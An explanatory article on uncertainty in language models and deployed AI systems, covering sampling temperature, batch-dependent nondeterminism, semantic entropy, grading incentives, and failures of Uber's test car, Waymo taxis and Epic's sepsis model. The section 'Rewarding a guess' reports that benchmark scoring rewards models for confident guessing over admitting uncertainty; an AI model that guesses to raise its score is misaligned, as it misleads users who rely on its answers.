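A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The software divides the logits by a number called the temperature, converts the results into probabilities with the softmax formula and draws a token at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose that only three tokens could complete the sentence "Stonefly larvae live in", and that their logits are 2, 1 and 0.

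| Temperature | "streams" | "rivers" | "lakes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, two runs in this example choose different tokens 49 percent of the time. A long answer contains hundreds of such choices, and each one affects the choices after it. At a temperature of zero, the software skips the formula and takes the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding.

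Users can't always choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 has no temperature setting, but its success rate stayed close to 96 percent in three runs of the same task. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) lists the default sampling settings of newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, as unknown because the providers don't disclose them.

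### Why temperature zero is not enough

Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer rounds each result to three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 each time, and the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,000 and 8, and their sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

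*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how both orders can occur on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models. When the chip has only one request to process, it splits each sum between its cores to keep them busy, but when it has several, it gives each core whole sums. Providers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the service is, so other people's questions can change the last digits of a calculation.

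Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identified changing batch sizes as the main cause. The lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results, which counts against the common explanation that answers vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server given the same set of requests would return the same answers, but each user controls only one request in the set.

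*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that repeated runs on one type of chip matched exactly at only 30 percent of positions. A single software routine caused the mismatches, and the runs became identical when the researchers turned it off.

Rounding changes the text only when two tokens are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run, while "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent in another. One changed token can change all the text after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests alone and then in changing batches. Typically, the first few hundred tokens matched, but the two versions quickly diverged after the first mismatch.

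### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" through the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

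The lab then replaced the routines that add numbers with versions that add them in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers became identical. The change slowed a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 to answer 1,000 requests.

The result has held up in other software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that in tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode gave up to 18 distinct outputs and the repaired mode always gave one. The repaired mode was about 34 percent slower on average. vLLM, another widely used server program, offers the repair as an option, but its *Batch Invariance* documentation still labels it a beta feature. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers built the same property into training and use with little loss of speed.

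Others have measured much larger slowdowns. Gond and colleagues found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the output of the whole batch fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that the repaired modes of two server programs took 1.6 to 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes. Both groups were promoting faster alternatives, so they had a reason to emphasise the slowdown. Xin and colleagues' method keeps the fast routines but stops the batch from influencing which ones the software selects, and they report that it takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal.

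The effect on accuracy also varies. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. In *MemCode* (2026), the accuracy of a question-answering system differed by at most 0.84 percentage points across six runs at temperature zero. Yuan and colleagues found a larger effect in models that write out many intermediate steps. Across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, one such model's accuracy on a competition with only 30 problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The variation disappeared when the model used 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

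They recommend either using 32-bit numbers for a single greedy run or sampling several times and reporting the average with error bars. A single greedy run can also bias the score because it sets the temperature to zero, a warning that *GYROval* (2026) attributes to Miller. For example, if the right one-word answer has a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.4, sampling gets the question right 60 percent of the time, while greedy decoding always gets it right. If the probabilities were reversed, greedy decoding would always get it wrong.

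### Grouping answers by meaning

The repaired model gave the same answer about Feynman 1,000 times, but it would have repeated a false birthplace just as consistently. In the original experiment, the model gave two different birthplaces, and both are correct. Counting different texts is therefore a poor way to measure uncertainty about a fact.

Semantic entropy tries to measure disagreement about meaning instead of wording. Kuhn and colleagues described the method in 2023. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) credits Farquhar and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2024, with using it to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The method has three steps:

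1. **Sample.** Ask the model the same question several times at a temperature above zero.
2. **Group.** Use a second model to check whether each of two answers implies the other, and put them in the same group if so.
3. **Calculate.** Find the entropy of the groups' shares, using the formula for spread that also measures a classifier's uncertainty.

Suppose someone asks ten times when Feynman was born. The correct year is 1918, and the answers in the table are invented.

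| Ten answers | Entropy over wordings (bits) | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 every time, in ten different wordings | 3.32 | 0 |
| 1918 six times, 1919 three times and 1921 once, in ten different wordings | 3.32 | 1.30 |
| 1919 every time, in identical wording | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33, or about 1.30 bits. Semantic entropy distinguishes the first two rows, which entropy over wordings can't do, but it gives the false answer in the last row the same score as the correct answers in the first. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes the score as a function of only the model's own output distribution, so a consistent error doesn't raise it.

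Semantic entropy can also be high when every answer is correct. If ten people ask for a stonefly genus and get ten different correct names, the semantic entropy is 3.32 bits. The grouping rule can also separate compatible answers. A strict check would put the birthplaces "Queens, New York" and "New York City" in different groups, because the first implies the second but not the other way round.

Recent results are mixed at best. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.595, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. BEACON's own method combined semantic entropy with 30 other signals and reached 0.825 in its best run. Its developers chose both the benchmark and the comparison, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Scores are also hard to compare across papers. *OpenHalDet* (2026), for example, does the grouping step with a different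 model than some earlier work used.

Methods for detecting hallucinations also differ in how much computation they need. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy needs several answers and a second model, while some other methods need only the token probabilities from a single answer. According to surveys the paper cites, detection has become only slightly more accurate despite the many new methods.

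### Uncertainty along a chain of steps

Many language models now write a long trace of intermediate steps before the answer. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) asked whether the uncertainty along a trace predicts a wrong answer. They used greedy decoding to test five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and small logic puzzles (ProntoQA).

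At each token, they calculated three numbers:

- The entropy of the model's predictions.
- The value p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.
- An estimate of epistemic uncertainty, based on how much p would change if the parameters changed slightly.

They made the same calculations for the final answer, which gave six series per trace. They summarised each series by its average near the start, middle and end, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier then used these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was correct.

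On the mathematics problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across the five models. The best AUROC from the first 300 tokens alone was 0.801. On the logic puzzles, the AUROC ranged from 0.519, close to chance, to 0.799. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each model and each set of problems, so these figures don't show that a classifier trained on mathematics would work on anything else.

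Wrong answers usually followed traces with higher uncertainty, but the estimated epistemic uncertainty of the final answer was lower when that answer was wrong. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that these wrong answers resemble the training data more closely than correct ones. If so, an answer can have low epistemic uncertainty and still be wrong. The estimate is an approximation, and they say nobody can strictly verify it.

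The paper's abstract associates a steeper decline in uncertainty with correct answers, but its discussion associates it with incorrect ones. The detailed results mostly support the abstract, with exceptions among the models trained to produce such traces.

### When the question is missing something

A model may also give varying answers because the question is unclear. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers focus too much on uncertainty about a network's parameters. They would count any uncertainty as epistemic if an experiment, such as asking the user a question, could reduce it. To measure this uncertainty, they replace the parameters with the missing context in the formula for mutual information, which gives the entropy of the answer minus its average entropy once the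 context is known.

Suppose a visitor asks when the fishing season opens, and a model answers "April" or "June" with equal probability. The entropy of its answer is 1 bit. If the visitor specifies trout, the model answers "April" with probability 0.95, and if the visitor specifies salmon, it answers "June" with probability 0.95. In either case the entropy falls to 0.29 bits, so asking which fish the visitor means would remove 0.71 bits without changing the model's parameters. Refusing to answer would avoid an error but wouldn't help the visitor.

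Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that Hou and colleagues used the same difference in 2024 to detect ambiguous questions. Hou's group called it aleatoric, which is supposed to mean irreducible, but proposed reducing it by asking the user for clarification. The broader definition removes this contradiction. However, the formula uses the model's own probabilities, so it can miss an ambiguity that doesn't affect them. If the model always answers "April" because its training data rarely mentioned salmon, the entropy is close to zero and the formula doesn't show a need to ask the user.

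### Rewarding a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) put much of the blame on training and grading when models give a wrong date instead of admitting uncertainty. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than a model gets for abstaining.

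Suppose two models answer the same 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 30, one model guesses and gets three right, while the other abstains.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Usual score | Score with a point off for each error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 73 | 27 | 0 | 73 | 46 |
| Abstains | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

Developers who want to top a leaderboard therefore have a reason to prefer the first model. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, want to change the scoring of the leading benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for hallucination. If each error loses one point, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. If each error loses three points, the chance must be above 75 percent. The right penalty depends on the use, since a high one also discourages answers that would usually be correct.

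*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that grading encourages guessing, but argues that fundamental limits and flawed data would cause some hallucination anyway. It adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones to cautious ones, and changing how benchmarks are scored would not alter that preference.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, so any factual description of one must be invented. It reports that models behave much the same way with rare concepts that do exist. This matches earlier findings that models are more likely to make up information about things that rarely appear in their training data. Someone who asks about an obscure stonefly therefore has more reason to check the answer than someone who asks about Feynman.

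A penalty for errors also works only if a model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. If a model gives a false birth year a probability of 95 percent, the answer passes even the 75 percent threshold.

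## What happens when deployed systems meet situations they were not built for?

Someone who doubts a birth year from a chatbot can look it up, but a driverless car has to act on its conclusions within seconds, and doctors have nothing to check when a hospital alarm stays silent. Investigators and medical researchers have documented several failures of such systems in enough detail to show which kind of uncertainty the designers mishandled.

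### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

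| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
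| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. Suppose something crossing a road is 0, 1.4 and 2.8 metres from the kerb at one-second intervals. From all three positions, a program can calculate a speed of 1.4 metres per second and predict that the object will be at 4.2 metres one second later. If the program has just reclassified the object and dropped the earlier positions, it has only one position left and can't calculate a speed. Uber's software then usually treated the object as stationary. When the object kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a second reading, the software predicted that it would follow its lane, which would have taken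 it safely past the car.

The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This was an unknown unknown for the software, although drivers know that people do it. The software also handled state uncertainty badly, because it acted on one label at a time instead of keeping several possibilities open. By discarding the track when the label changed from "vehicle" to "bicycle", it also made an identity error, in effect treating one object as two.

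The Oregon insect classifier had no output for things outside its list. Uber's software had one, "other", but recognising something as unknown helps only if the system then responds sensibly. The software assumed that such objects were stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 243 feet away, and braking within the software's limits would have stopped it in roughly 140 feet. The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then withheld braking for one second, while the car travelled about 60 feet. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator to step in. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because the design did not allow hard braking that would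 only make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at about 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's impairment and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. After the crash, Uber re-enabled that braking and changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's label changes.

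### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and to stay stopped. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began to stop or slow for such buses and then drive on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains why. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions sometimes led the software to treat a waiting car as possibly in the bus's way and move it.

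The model included buses, flashing lights and stop arms, so the cars faced state uncertainty about what the bus would do. The software handled this uncertainty badly. If a bus is letting children off, moving could injure one of them, while waiting unnecessarily delays the car by only a few seconds. A planner that prepares for the worst case would have kept the cars stopped. For the engineers, however, the interaction between the old feature and the new predictions was an unknown unknown.

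Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. It reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault. The Austin school district alone had documented 19 incidents by 24 November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025). *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 incidents in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January. At least four of the Austin violations came after the November update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

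One of the later incidents happened for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The system had detected a known unknown and referred it to a person, as designers of novelty detectors often recommend, but the person was wrong. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

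On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but some incidents don't lead to citations, including the first known one, on 22 September 2025.

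Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and has pointed to more than 10,000 violations a year by humans in Austin. But humans drive far more of the cars there, so a fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

### A sepsis alarm that changed with the hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a patient-records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis.

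Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model's AUROC, the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, was only 0.63. According to NHLBI, a US government research institute for heart, lung and blood diseases, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent), yet raised alerts in 18 percent of all hospitalisations. Of the roughly 6,900 hospitalisations with alerts, only about one in eight involved a patient with sepsis.

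Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The threshold affects how many cases a model misses and how many false alarms it raises, but it can't explain the poor AUROC, because that measure covers every threshold.

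Part of the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis prediction tool came from different definitions of sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's view that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. A model trained on imprecise labels can match them well and still predict the wrong thing.

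Distribution shift also contributed. The Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external tests.

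The model's accuracy also depended on when the data were recorded. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, but doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect an infection. An early warning is most useful before patients have received tests or treatment, but when researchers used only data from that stage, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

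Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had already tuned it.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
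| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60 percent of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, where the old version's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But if the Michigan hospital copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. Even at MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, four out of five flagged patients did not have sepsis, because the disease was rare there. The last row reflects Epic's advice not to rely on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the model gives no usable early warning for those patients.

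As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

### Why passing a test is not enough

More testing before release might have caught some of these faults. But testing alone can't show that a rare failure is rare enough. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5 percent:

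(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A system that passes 1,000 trials may still fail up to about three times in 1,000. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016, when US drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take over 12 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

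The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the test. Before the crash, Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had injured a pedestrian, the upper bound on the injury rate would still be about one in 17,000 trips. A situation that arises once in 100,000 trips has a 61 percent chance of never appearing in 50,000. The operators could also step in, so the record measured cars and operators together and gave little evidence of what the software would do if the operator looked away.

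Waymo's fault appeared with one software release, so no amount of driving with earlier versions could have revealed it. Strictly, the count of miles restarts whenever an update changes how the car drives. Simulation can supply miles much faster, but a simulator leaves out whatever its programmers did not think of.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

Engineers therefore combine testing with a search for situations they have missed. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken. The Tempe crash, though not an example from the standard, fits this description because Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

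| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian on a crosswalk, after tests show that the car stops | A pedestrian away from a crosswalk, for Uber's 2018 software |
| **Unknown** | An odd vehicle that nobody tested but the car would avoid anyway | A stopped school bus, for Waymo's August 2025 release before anyone noticed the fault |

Engineers reduce the number of known unsafe scenarios by redesigning the vehicle or restricting its use. They look for unknown unsafe scenarios through analysis, simulation and road trials. Once they find one, they can work on it. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but not proof that no unknown scenarios remain.

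Nobody can count unknown scenarios directly, but Good and Turing's formula for unseen species gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. If a fleet has recorded 500 hazardous events and 20 of those were the only one of their kind, that chance is about 4 percent. The estimate becomes unreliable when conditions change, for example after a software update.

The Tempe crash arguably involved a known risk. The NTSB faulted Uber for failing to manage the "anticipated" risk of its software's limitations. Better methods for finding unknown scenarios would not have helped, because the company could already have identified this risk.

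A car can also injure someone in a known scenario, even when it reacts well. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school. Waymo said, as Blad reports, that the car braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. If Waymo is right, the automation made the collision much less severe. But the comparison assumes that the human driver was also going 17 miles per hour, and a careful driver might have gone more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave in school zones.

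### Limits on where a system runs

Developers can also declare the conditions in which a system may operate, such as a mapped area, a range of speeds or dry weather. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Waymo's cars drive without a human at the wheel, but only within such limits.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car met a flooded road with a 40 mile per hour limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the car detected potentially impassable water, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict service where there was a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. Narrowing the cars' operating limits like this is the quickest kind of repair, because the software doesn't have to get better at judging water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when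 it filed the report in May.

Such limits exclude only conditions that somebody has thought of. Waymo's did not exclude encounters with stopped school buses. Limits also restrict when a system can be used, which gives companies a reason to set them loosely. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were picking up and dropping off children, and a district spokesperson told CBS News that the company had refused. The sepsis model's rule about the first hour avoids unreliable scores, but at Michigan it left out 30 percent of sepsis cases.

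A system also needs a fallback for when it can't continue. For Uber's car this was the operator, and for the Waymo car in January it was the remote assistant. Stopping is another option, but it isn't always safe. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that when a power failure in San Francisco turned off traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's taxis stopped and blocked other cars. A fallback has to work even when the same event affects every vehicle, because a whole fleet stopping at once can block the streets, while one stopped car is only a nuisance.

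### Near misses and reliable organisations

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they reveal a problem sooner. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every death. If a fleet drives 2.75 million miles without a near miss, the 3/n rule gives the same bound on deaths as 275 million miles without a death. But the two bounds match only if the ratio stays at 100, and a new kind of failure may have a very different ratio.

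The Tempe operator had what amounts to a near miss about 23 minutes before the crash, when she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same road during an earlier loop of the route. Nothing happened, and she continued to the second loop. A camera was recording her, but the NTSB found that Uber's supervision of its operators was ineffective.

Waymo did better at first. Its own monitoring detected the event of 22 September, which had not led to a collision or a citation. Engineers identified the fault in October, and every affected car had the update 56 days after that first event. All 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault came during those 56 days. NHTSA's later inquiry suggests that the fix was incomplete or that something else was also wrong.

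High-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, do dangerous work with very few accidents. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld described their common habits in 1999. Staff treat small failures as signs of larger ones and distrust simple explanations. They pay close attention to daily operations, practise recovering from mistakes, and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decisions, regardless of rank. Dietterich has argued that in high-risk uses, an AI system and the people around it must work together as an organisation of this kind. NET-VISA and the analysts who check the events it suggests are a modest example.

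The evidence that these practices reduce harm is mostly indirect. Researchers chose high-reliability organisations because of their good safety records, so studies of them can't show how many organisations with the same habits had bad records. Airline pilots in the United States have been able to report near misses in confidence since 1976, and flying has become much safer, but aircraft and training also improved over that period. The NTSB's conclusion that Uber's changes reduced the risk of testing is an expert judgement, not a measured fall in crashes.

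Medicine can provide stronger evidence because sepsis is common enough for controlled trials. Wong and colleagues did not design their 2026 study to show whether the model saves lives, but they cite a 2022 randomised trial in which Tarabichi and colleagues used a sepsis warning system to get antibiotics to emergency patients sooner. A similar trial of safety practices in driverless cars would be far harder because fatal crashes are so rare that each group might have to drive hundreds of millions of miles before a difference showed.
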